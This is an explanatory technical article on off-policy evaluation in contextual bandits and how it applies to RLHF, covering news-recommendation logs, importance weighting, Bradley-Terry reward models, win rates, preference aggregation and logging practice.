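# Off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits and its use with human preference feedback

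## Logged data, policy value and how RLHF fits the bandit setting

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using data collected under a different rule. Researchers developed these methods for problems such as choosing which advertisement to show or which treatment to give, where testing every candidate rule on real people is slow, expensive or dangerous. More recently, they have applied them to language models, which are trained partly on human judgements of their answers. Developers want to know whether judgements of an old model's answers can help assess a new model.

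### One action, one reward

The standard formal setting is the contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A player facing several machines learns only what the chosen machine pays. "Contextual" means that the player also has some information before choosing.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) modelled the Yahoo! front page as a contextual bandit problem in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. Human editors maintained a changing pool of articles, and on each visit the system chose one for the most prominent position. It had some information about the visitor, such as age band, location and past reading on Yahoo! sites. Each record in the log held the information about the visitor and the articles, the article shown, and whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different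 article.

In symbols, a context $x$ arrives from an unknown distribution $D$, the system takes one action $a$, and a reward $r$ follows (here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise). A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible action a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ in a given context. The logging policy $\pi_0$ is the one that produced the records $(x_i, a_i, r_i)$, for $i = 1, \dots, n$. The target policy $\pi$ is the one whose performance is in question, and its value is the average reward it would earn if someone deployed it:

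$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid x, a\,]$$

In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014) point out that a policy's value on a news page is the average click probability per visit. They also state the assumption that the current action does not affect which context comes next. This is roughly true when strangers visit a web page, but not during a course of medical treatment, where a drug given today affects the patient's condition tomorrow.

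Averaging the logged rewards estimates $V(\pi_0)$, the value of the logging policy, regardless of which target policy is being evaluated. Suppose half of all visitors are young and half are old. Young visitors click on an article about phones 10% of the time and on one about pensions 2% of the time. For old visitors, the rates are 2% and 8%. If the logging policy shows every visitor the phone article with probability 0.8 and the pension article otherwise, the logged click rate will average about 5.8%. A target policy that shows the phone article to young visitors and the pension article to old visitors has a value of 9%, but the log's average is still about 5.8%.

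The general way to correct the estimate is to weight each record by how much more or less often the target policy would have taken the logged action than the old policy did. Keeping only the records in which the logged article is the one the target policy would have shown is not enough. In this example, that gives 9.6%, which is too high. The old policy showed phones to young visitors four times as often as it showed pensions to old visitors, so the remaining records contain four young visitors for every old one.

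Simple filtering works when the logging policy chose among $K$ articles uniformly at random. Every record then has the same chance, $1/K$, of passing the filter, so the records that pass are a fair sample of what the target policy would have met. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this on about 40 million visits from ten days in November 2009, with around 20 articles available at any moment. They compared the click rates from filtering with those from running the same policy live on a separate group of visitors, and the two were very close every day.

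Their further comparisons were messier because editors sometimes forced an article onto the page for a while, and the log did not record when. This distorted the ratio of offline to live click rates by an amount that changed from day to day, but the distortion was roughly the same for different policies. Regressing one policy's daily ratio on another's gave slopes of 1.02 and 1.11 in two comparisons, where identical distortion would give exactly 1. So the estimates were more trustworthy for comparing policies than for predicting the click rate itself, though I would hesitate to rely on them to compare policies whose click rates differ only slightly.

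No calculation can make up for a log that lacks the relevant actions. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, note that if two policies systematically disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of contexts, an error of order $\varepsilon$ is in general unavoidable. Overlap rules this out by requiring the logging policy to have a positive probability of taking any action the target policy might take. Agarwal and Kakade also caution that a policy value estimated from a log describes what would have happened had the target policy been running when the data were collected. It is a forecast only if the distribution of contexts and rewards stays the same.

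### When to run the live test instead

An A/B test sends a random share of live traffic to the target policy and measures its value directly. It doesn't need importance weights or overlap with an earlier policy. When the test is safe and takes few resources, it is a better method than off-policy evaluation.

Testing a new policy on live traffic is often difficult and risky. Li and colleagues cite the engineering work needed to put an experimental policy into production, the harm a bad policy may do to users, and the difficulty of repeating a comparison when click rates vary so much over time. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, add that live testing does not scale to many target policies. If fifty variants share the traffic equally, each gets only 2% of it, which makes each estimate noisier. A single log can be used to evaluate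 all fifty, including those devised after the data was collected.

If the target policy already exists when data collection begins, Agarwal and Kakade sensibly suggest letting it choose the action on some share of contexts, such as half. The case for a live test is stronger when there are only one or two finished candidates, when rewards arrive quickly, and when there is little risk of harm. It is also stronger when a candidate takes actions the old policy never took, because the log has no data on their rewards. Off-policy estimates are most useful earlier, for narrowing a long list of candidates to the few worth testing live.

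### RLHF in four steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its output when nobody can write down a formula for good output. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now one part of "post-training", the methods that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI published in 2022, and has four steps if data collection is counted separately.

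**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model that only continues text on demonstrations of good answers, around 10,000 in the classic recipe. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting point that later training should stay fairly close to.

To collect preference data, developers have the model generate alternative responses to each of many prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT's reward model, according to Lambert), and a person says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the person preferred that response. Some interfaces let the person rate how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight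 points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice of the better response before training.

**A reward model.** The next task is to turn choices into scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

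$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. To fit the rewards, developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$, and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the loss

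$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

where $y_i^{w}$ is the response the person chose and $y_i^{l}$ the one they rejected. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen response well above the other, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the model has the order badly wrong.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so we can estimate only those differences from the data. Adding 5 to the reward of every response leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the same is true if we add a different constant for each prompt. The average reward of a single policy is therefore defined only up to an arbitrary constant. The difference in average reward between two policies on the same prompts is unaffected, because the constant added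 for each prompt cancels.

**Optimisation with a penalty.** Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its responses score well, while charging it for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

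KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the new policy generates. It is zero when the two policies agree, and a larger $\beta$ keeps them closer. RLHF includes the penalty because the reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find responses that score highly but that people don't like, a failure known as reward overoptimisation.

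This last step has an off-policy problem, because the reward model learned from responses that an earlier policy generated, and optimisation moves the policy towards responses of a different kind. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the reward model during optimisation, with a correction for this shift. On a summarisation task, judged by a separate and stronger reward model instead of humans, the share of summaries that beat the dataset's reference summaries rose from 59.6% under standard training to 71.7%. A variant that changed only the KL term reached 67.5%, so the correction accounts for less than half of the gain.

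### From articles to answers

The two settings line up as follows.

| Contextual bandit | News page | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Visitor and available articles | Prompt |
| Action | Article shown | Whole response |
| Reward | Click or no click | A person's rating or choice |
| Policy | Rule for picking an article | Language model |
| Logging policy | Rule in use when the log was made | Model whose responses people judged |

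A language model is a policy in exactly the sense defined above, because it assigns a probability to each response given a prompt. It generates the response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Liu and colleagues observe that many RLHF methods adopt the bandit simplification and treat prompts as independent. Lambert explains that this fits because, in the standard set-up, the response doesn't determine the next prompt and the reward applies to the response as a whole. The simplification fits less well in a real conversation, where the response influences what the user types next.

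"Reward" has two meanings here. In the table it is the judgement a person gave, while in the optimisation step it is the reward model's score, which predicts such judgements. A policy can raise this score without getting better judgements from people.

Each round of language model training tends to bring new human feedback on the newest model's responses. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, ask whether a new model could be evaluated with the feedback that people gave on another model's responses. This has the same form as the news problem, but the numbers are very different.

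Dudík and colleagues assume a finite and "typically not too large" set of actions, which 20 articles easily satisfies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Filtering the log for matching actions discards 19 records in 20 on the news page, but practically all of them with free-form text, because two models seldom write the same paragraph. Bhargava and colleagues make the problem manageable by restricting each prompt to a fixed list of its most frequent responses, with seven entries in their synthetic experiments. This is a reasonable way to study estimators, but it doesn't show how they behave on text of ordinary length.

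The reward is also often relative. Unlike a click on an article, a choice between two responses shows only how one compares with the other. People may prefer a response to a poor alternative but not to a good one, and as Lambert notes, the chosen response need not even be correct. Ratings and thumbs-up buttons give each response its own reward, so the bandit formulas apply unchanged. With pairwise choices, one must first define "policy value". A common definition is the win rate, the probability that people prefer a policy's response to that of a specified opponent.

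On the news page, the reward is recorded automatically once an article is shown, but trying out a new policy means using it on real visitors. With a language model, anyone who has the model can generate thousands of new responses to old prompts at little cost and without exposing users to them, but someone still has to judge the responses. Lambert puts a human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10, and a label from an AI model at less than one cent. Ten thousand comparisons therefore cost roughly $10,000 to $100,000 with human labels and under $100 with AI labels. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) accordingly treats comparing two models as a problem of estimating the win rate with as few human annotations as possible.

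The alternative to off-policy evaluation for a website is a live experiment on its visitors, whereas for a language model it is usually a new batch of paid comparisons. Collecting these comparisons is safe, fairly quick and possible for anyone with the budget. Old human labels are therefore worth reusing only if the resulting estimate is accurate enough to save a good part of that expense.

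## Choosing what to estimate when the reward is a preference

On a news page, the obvious quantity to estimate is the click rate. When a log holds human judgements of text, several quantities could count as a policy's value, and they can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

### Four candidates

If people rate responses one at a time, the simplest target is the mean rating, which is the policy value $V(\pi)$ defined earlier with a person's rating as the reward $r$. Ratings of logged responses identify it wherever the logging policy overlaps with the target policy. The result is easy to read, for example 4.1 out of 5 or 87% thumbs up. However, an average treats every step on the rating scale as equal, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that a score of 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than a score of 5.

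With pairwise choices, the usual target is the win rate against an opponent policy $\mu$:

$$W_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\; P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

Here $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. Identifying the win rate requires logged comparisons between the opponent's responses and responses that $\pi$ might give, but it does not require the Bradley-Terry model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes the reference policy as the opponent and assumes that this policy also generated both responses in every logged pair, so each record already contains a response from the opponent.

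A third target is the mean latent reward, where $r$ is the hidden Bradley-Terry reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(x, y)$$

Comparisons identify $J$ only if the Bradley-Terry model holds, and even then only up to a constant.

The last candidate is agreement between a policy's ranking and people's. Bhargava and colleagues have the policy produce a ranked list $A = (a_1, \dots, a_K)$, which a person then reorders. They define the policy's value as the probability that its first response is also the person's favourite:

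$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; P(a_1 \text{ is the favourite in } A \mid x, A)$$

Logged lists with a person's favourite marked identify how often people prefer a policy's first response to the others it lists. The policy supplies all of these responses, so a high value means that it orders them as people would, even if none of them is good. Suppose policy A almost always lists a response with reward 5 and then one with reward 4, while policy B almost always lists one with reward 1 and then one with reward 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model both policies score 73%, although people would choose A's worse response over B's better one 95% of the time.

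Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, try to narrow the choice for comparison data with two requirements. For a single prompt, response and opposing response, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the response. Prompts, responses and opponents must also count in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that only measures of the following form meet both requirements, where $h$ is any strictly increasing function:

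$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\; h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

With $h(p) = p$, this is the win rate. With $h(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds, this equals $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$ under the Bradley-Terry model, because the log-odds of $\sigma(z)$ is $z$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* credits Azar and colleagues with a training objective that covers both cases.

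The proof excludes ranking accuracy, a popular measure of how often a model orders logged pairs the same way people did. A model may score well on pairs it would rarely generate. But the proof leaves open the choice between win rate and mean latent reward. Someone who judges a policy by its worst 1% of answers would also reject the proportionality requirement.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

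Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an additive constant, so a mean reward of 2.3 has no meaning until we specify which response or policy has reward 0. A sensible convention is to subtract the reference policy's mean reward on each prompt. A mean reward of 0 then means that a policy does as well as the reference policy.

The constants cancel in the difference between two policies' values only if both policies receive the same mix of prompts. Suppose the constant is 3 for coding prompts and 0 for all others. If coding makes up 60% of one policy's prompts and 40% of the other's, the constant adds 0.6 to the difference.

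Comparisons must also link the responses. If people compare response 1 with 2, and 3 with 4, but never compare across the pairs, the rewards in each pair have their own free constant, so the gap between responses 1 and 3 could be anything. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, find that the amount of data the fit needs depends on two factors, this connectivity and the margin by which people prefer one response to another.

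Even a well-identified difference in mean reward rests on the strong assumption that the odds of a choice measure the importance of the improvement, because it adds up gains on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected response in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as about equal. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only better-or-worse labels can always find the model a developer would most prefer, since the labels don't show how much a gain on one prompt matters relative to a gain on another.

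Their alternative is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five raters, who reported that each item took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label it had to predict, but the result still shows that the stated amounts are not just noise. The raters didn't have to pay, so the amounts may differ from what people would really pay.

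### Two policies, two orders

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and the opponent's responses always have reward 0. Policy A always earns a reward of 1. Policy B earns 4 or −1 with equal chance. Their win rates are

$$W(A) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73, \qquad W(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98 + 0.27) \approx 0.63$$

and their mean latent rewards are

$$J(A) = 1, \qquad J(B) = \tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 1.5$$

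A has a higher win rate than B but a lower mean reward. Raising a response's reward by 3, from 1 to 4, increases its chance of winning by only 0.25, because that chance was already high. Lowering the reward by 2, from 1 to −1, reduces the chance by 0.46. Each of B's poor answers therefore lowers its win rate by more than each of its excellent answers raises it.

The right order depends on what a reward of 4 represents. If it means that B gives a correct solution where A gives only a decent attempt, B's average gain may well be worth having. If it means a small improvement that everybody notices, the mean reward exaggerates the improvement. High rewards are also hard to estimate from choices, because telling a reward of 4 from a reward of 5 against this opponent requires distinguishing a 98.2% chance of winning from 99.3%.

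Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, all the measures in their family share the same best policy. The example is consistent with this, because a policy that always earned 4 would beat both A and B on either measure. The measures can differ only in how they rank imperfect policies, which are the ones people need to evaluate.

### How the opponent changes the answer

Nothing about A and B changes in the table below except the policy they face.

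| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latent reward | 1 | 1.5 |
| Win rate against an opponent with reward 0 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Win rate against an opponent with reward 3 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Win rate against each other | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Policy A, with its steady reward of 1, nearly always loses to the stronger opponent, while B's good answers often win. B also beats A head to head, even though A does better against the weaker opponent. Win rates against a third policy are therefore not a reliable way to tell whether people prefer A or B.

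Pairwise preferences between policies can even form a cycle. Suppose the first of three policies produces responses with rewards of 20, 40 or 90, the second 10, 60 or 80, and the third 30, 50 or 70, each with equal probability. Suppose also that these gaps are large enough that the response with the higher reward almost always wins. The first policy then beats the second in about five comparisons out of nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first at the same rate. This happens even though all three policies have a mean reward of 50 and every rater agrees on which responses are better.

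Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that disagreement can produce cycles among single responses too. If three equally common types of rater rank responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the orders $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, then two thirds prefer $a$ to $b$, two thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce these preferences. If the log contains each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. The win rate is still well defined, but the order it gives depends on the opponent, since $a$ does better than $c$ against $b$, and $b$ does better than $a$ against $c$.

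In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for these effects in rankings of 20 language models. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, acted as the judge, choosing between responses in place of a person. The researchers ranked the models by win rate against a fixed opponent, using each of the 20 models in turn as that opponent. Only 20% of the models held the same rank in every list. In four groups of three models, the judge's choices were intransitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the models were of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, choices were intransitive on 21% to 23% of prompts. The researchers found no cycles among models after averaging over prompts and presenting each pair of responses in both orders.

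"Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge" attributes the unstable ranks to intransitive judgements. But policies A and B swap ranks without any intransitive judgements, so some of the instability could come from averaging over responses of uneven quality. The paper proposes a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to the results to rank them. After adjustment for response length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. The gain is modest, but a round-robin also means that the ranking no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of one opponent.

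### Averaging over people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. Its example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 1.2 units, yet the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons.

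They prove that a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such data orders responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to a response from the pool of alternatives. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let $D_x$ be the distribution of logged responses to prompt $x$, and let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each $\hat r(y)$ is zero, which gives

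$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_x}\, P(y \succ z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_x}\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so the response with the higher fitted reward has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give every response its own value.

If the logging policy generated the alternatives, a response's Borda count is its win rate against the logging policy. A reward model fitted to preferences from raters who disagree therefore ranks individual responses by how often they would beat the logging policy's responses. It may still rank policies differently than their win rates would, because averaging rewards and averaging win probabilities can give opposite results, as they did for A and B. When raters disagree, the mean fitted reward is generally neither a win rate nor the average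 benefit to the raters.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so the Borda count favours red although most people put blue first. Many developers reduce several votes on a pair to one majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts the majority contests each option wins. Blue wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, but we can't tell from the votes which colour would please the group more, because they don't record how strongly anyone feels.

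The fitted order also depends on how often other responses appear in the log. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5, and the first has 4.5. But if the third response's share of the logged alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, the first response overtakes the second in the Borda order, even with unlimited data. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so these shares are partly an accident of sampling. A win rate against the logging policy also depends on them, but explicitly, because that policy is part of the definition.

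A better fitting method would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot always recover the order of responses by average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much can be lost. They give each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that the person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(y) - u(y')))$, where a larger $\eta$ means less random choices. When each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, every rule has some population for which the best achievable average utility exceeds what the rule delivers by a factor of about

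$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

For $\eta = 5$, the factor is about 2.5. The Borda count's worst case is higher, but at most the square of that factor, about 6.4.

These bounds come from extreme populations, in which a small minority cares intensely about one response and everyone else is nearly indifferent. But the fitted reward does order responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Average utility can also be questioned as a goal, because it favours the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

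Distributional preference learning is a proposed way to detect hidden context. The model estimates a distribution of utilities for each response, for example a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. Developers can then calculate how much of the variation in utility the responses explain. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The explained share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A low share suggests that one average covers conflicting standards, though it doesn't show what each group wants. To learn that, developers need more information about raters. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of rater types, under some conditions on how preferences vary.

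### Ranking policies and stating their level

Choosing between candidate policies requires knowing only which has the higher value, so errors that shift all the estimates equally do no harm. Deciding whether a policy is good enough to release, or whether an improvement justifies its cost, requires estimating values on a scale with a known meaning. Bhargava and colleagues therefore measure both their estimators' absolute error in a policy's value and whether the estimators rank policies correctly.

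Ranking policies is also harder than ranking responses. Scoring the responses of A and B by their chance of beating the opponent, instead of by their latent reward, would reverse the ranking of the two policies without changing the ranking of the responses. A reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses is therefore weak evidence that its average scores rank policies correctly.

The win rate against the current model is the natural quantity to estimate when deciding whether to replace that model. It has a meaningful threshold at one half, and the current model is often the logging policy, so its responses are already in the log. When there are several candidates, comparing them all with a baseline of similar strength works better than using a weak one that they all beat easily. The ranking is worth checking against a second baseline, and the final two candidates should be compared directly.

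Win rates are less suitable for tracking quality over the years, because what a 60% win rate means depends on the opponent. Mean ratings are better for this, as long as the scale, the instructions and the mix of raters stay the same. When the decision involves trading a large gain on a few prompts against small gains on many, willingness to pay or another measure of intensity is more appropriate. The mean latent reward can replace such a measure only if the odds of a choice reflect how much the improvement matters. Ranking agreement fits a narrower task, in which a system drafts several replies and must rank the best one first.

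If a few very bad answers would outweigh many good ones, none of these averages is adequate, and the share of responses below an acceptable standard is a better target. Estimating that share requires rating or labeling responses individually, because a response can win a comparison and still be unacceptable.

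## Collecting logs that can be reused

Much of the information that off-policy evaluation needs is easy to save when a system makes a decision but hard or impossible to recover later. A system can run for years without recording how likely it was to choose a different action, and no one will notice the problem until they try to evaluate a new policy with its data.

### What each record must hold

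Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, a Microsoft system they built after finding problems in earlier logs. When the system takes an action, it immediately saves the context, the action and the action's probability under a unique key. The reward arrives later, often through different software, and the key links it to the record. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Using the Command Line*, a tutorial by maxpagels for the open-source program Vowpal Wabbit, a whole record fits on one line: `1:1:0.5 | user_age:25`. This means that the system chose action 1 with probability 0.5 for a 25-year-old user, and the resulting cost was 1.

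A language model needs the same fields, but each one holds more.

| Field | What to save | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything the model received, including system prompt, earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool results | The target policy can't answer the same prompt |
| Action | The exact tokens generated, before any filter or edit | The probability belongs to a different response |
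| Propensity | The probability of each token after all sampling settings | There is no reliable importance weight |
| Reward | The rating or choice, who gave it and under what instructions, with "no rating" as a separate value | Analysts may read silence as a judgement |
| Version | Model weights, sampling settings and software | Records from different policies look alike |
| Comparison | Both responses, each with its own propensity, and their display order | A preference for the first position looks like a difference in quality |

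Agarwal and colleagues give examples of these failures. Some systems stored a reference to a database entry instead of the visitor's features, and another process updated the entry before anyone used the log. On Microsoft's MSN news page, editors sometimes locked an article in place. Typical systems then record the editors' article with the probability of the article the algorithm chose. A safety filter that replaces a chatbot's response creates the same mismatch.

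If one article attracts clicks within seconds and another within minutes, counting clicks early favours the first, so the MSN deployment waited ten minutes for every reward. If none has arrived by then, the system can record a default reward of 0. This is right for clicks, because not clicking is itself the outcome, but it would be wrong for ratings, because a person who doesn't rate a response still has an opinion of it.

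When people compare two responses, the display order should be randomized and recorded. If people choose the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, a new model that always appears first could have a 60% win rate without being any better. The probability of drawing the pair should be recorded too. If the system draws the two responses independently, this is the product of their propensities. But many systems redraw when the two are identical, and the product must then be divided by the probability that two draws differ. This correction is noticeable for one-word answers but makes almost no difference for essays.

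### Randomising on purpose

The simplest way to ensure overlap with any target policy is epsilon-greedy, which picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action that currently seems best. MSN used $\epsilon = 0.33$. With 20 articles, each would be shown with probability at least $0.33/20 = 0.0165$, so no importance weight could exceed about 61.

Random choices lose clicks whenever the random article is worse than the favourite. This loss was evidently acceptable at MSN, where Agarwal and colleagues report click rates more than 25% above the editors' ordering on one prominent part of the page. Randomising less loses fewer clicks but makes the log less informative. In their error bound, halving the smallest probability of showing any article doubles the number of records needed for the same precision. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the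 number of policies, so one well-randomised log can be used to evaluate a very large number of them.

A cautious operator may prefer to randomise only slightly. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) considers a system whose action is a set of numerical weights, which the operator varies by a few per cent around their current values. The log then has no data on policies that go beyond this range. The average importance weight is a useful check, since it should be close to 1 when there is overlap and is expected to be lower for these policies.

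### Deterministic logging policies

Some systems choose actions deterministically. In a real-time advertising auction, the highest bidder wins with probability one, and *Breaking Determinism* (2025) notes that business or performance constraints often rule out randomising the result.

The size of the resulting error is known exactly. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, derive it for ranked lists, and for a single action it becomes

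$$\text{bias} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \sum_{a:\, \pi_0(a \mid x) = 0} \pi(a \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid x, a\,]$$

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) averages logged rewards multiplied by their importance weights. It in effect gives a reward of zero to any action the logging policy could not take, which biases the estimate if the target policy would earn rewards from those actions. In the example of the phone and pension articles, imagine that the logging policy showed everyone the phone article. The target policy shows phones to the young, who click 10% of the time, and pensions to the old, who click 8% of the time. Its true value is 9%, but IPS gives 5% because the old visitors, who are half of the total, contribute nothing to the estimate, and more records from the same logging policy would not correct this.

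*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes a partial remedy, which is to treat a sequence of different policies as a single random one. If a site showed only an article about phones one week and only an article about pensions the next, each article has a propensity of one half in the combined log. This works if the visitors and their tastes were the same in both weeks, which is doubtful if one week included a holiday. Another partial remedy is to compare cases on either side of a decision boundary. If a shop sends a coupon to every customer with a score above 50, customers scoring 49 and 51 are nearly alike, so comparing them shows what the coupon does for customers near the cutoff, but little about what it would do for customers scoring 10.

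Tanaka and colleagues instead use the randomness in users' clicks. Even when the old policy always showed the same ranked list, users clicked on different items in it. The estimator weights each click by the item's click probability under the new ranking divided by its click probability under the old one. In their example, the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.48, so the weight is 2.4. The method is unbiased if what happens after a click, such as a purchase, depends only on the item, and if the click probabilities are known. In practice, they have to be estimated. The method doesn't work for a chatbot that gives one answer, because the user has no list to choose from.

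Information about entirely new actions has to come from outside the log. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other domains, which requires assuming that their rewards resemble those in the target domain.

If the old policy randomised but nobody saved the probabilities, analysts can fit a classifier that predicts the action from the context and use its output as the propensity. This works only if the log contains everything that influenced the choice. It can also hide a lack of overlap, because classifiers tend to give smooth probabilities. For example, a classifier may assign 5% to an action that a fixed rule had made impossible, and the resulting weights will look ordinary.

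### How sampling settings change the propensity of text

A language model usually randomises anyway, because it draws each token from a probability distribution. But developers seldom use the model's own distribution unchanged. Temperature $T$ raises each token's probability $p(v)$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u} p(u)^{1/T}}$$

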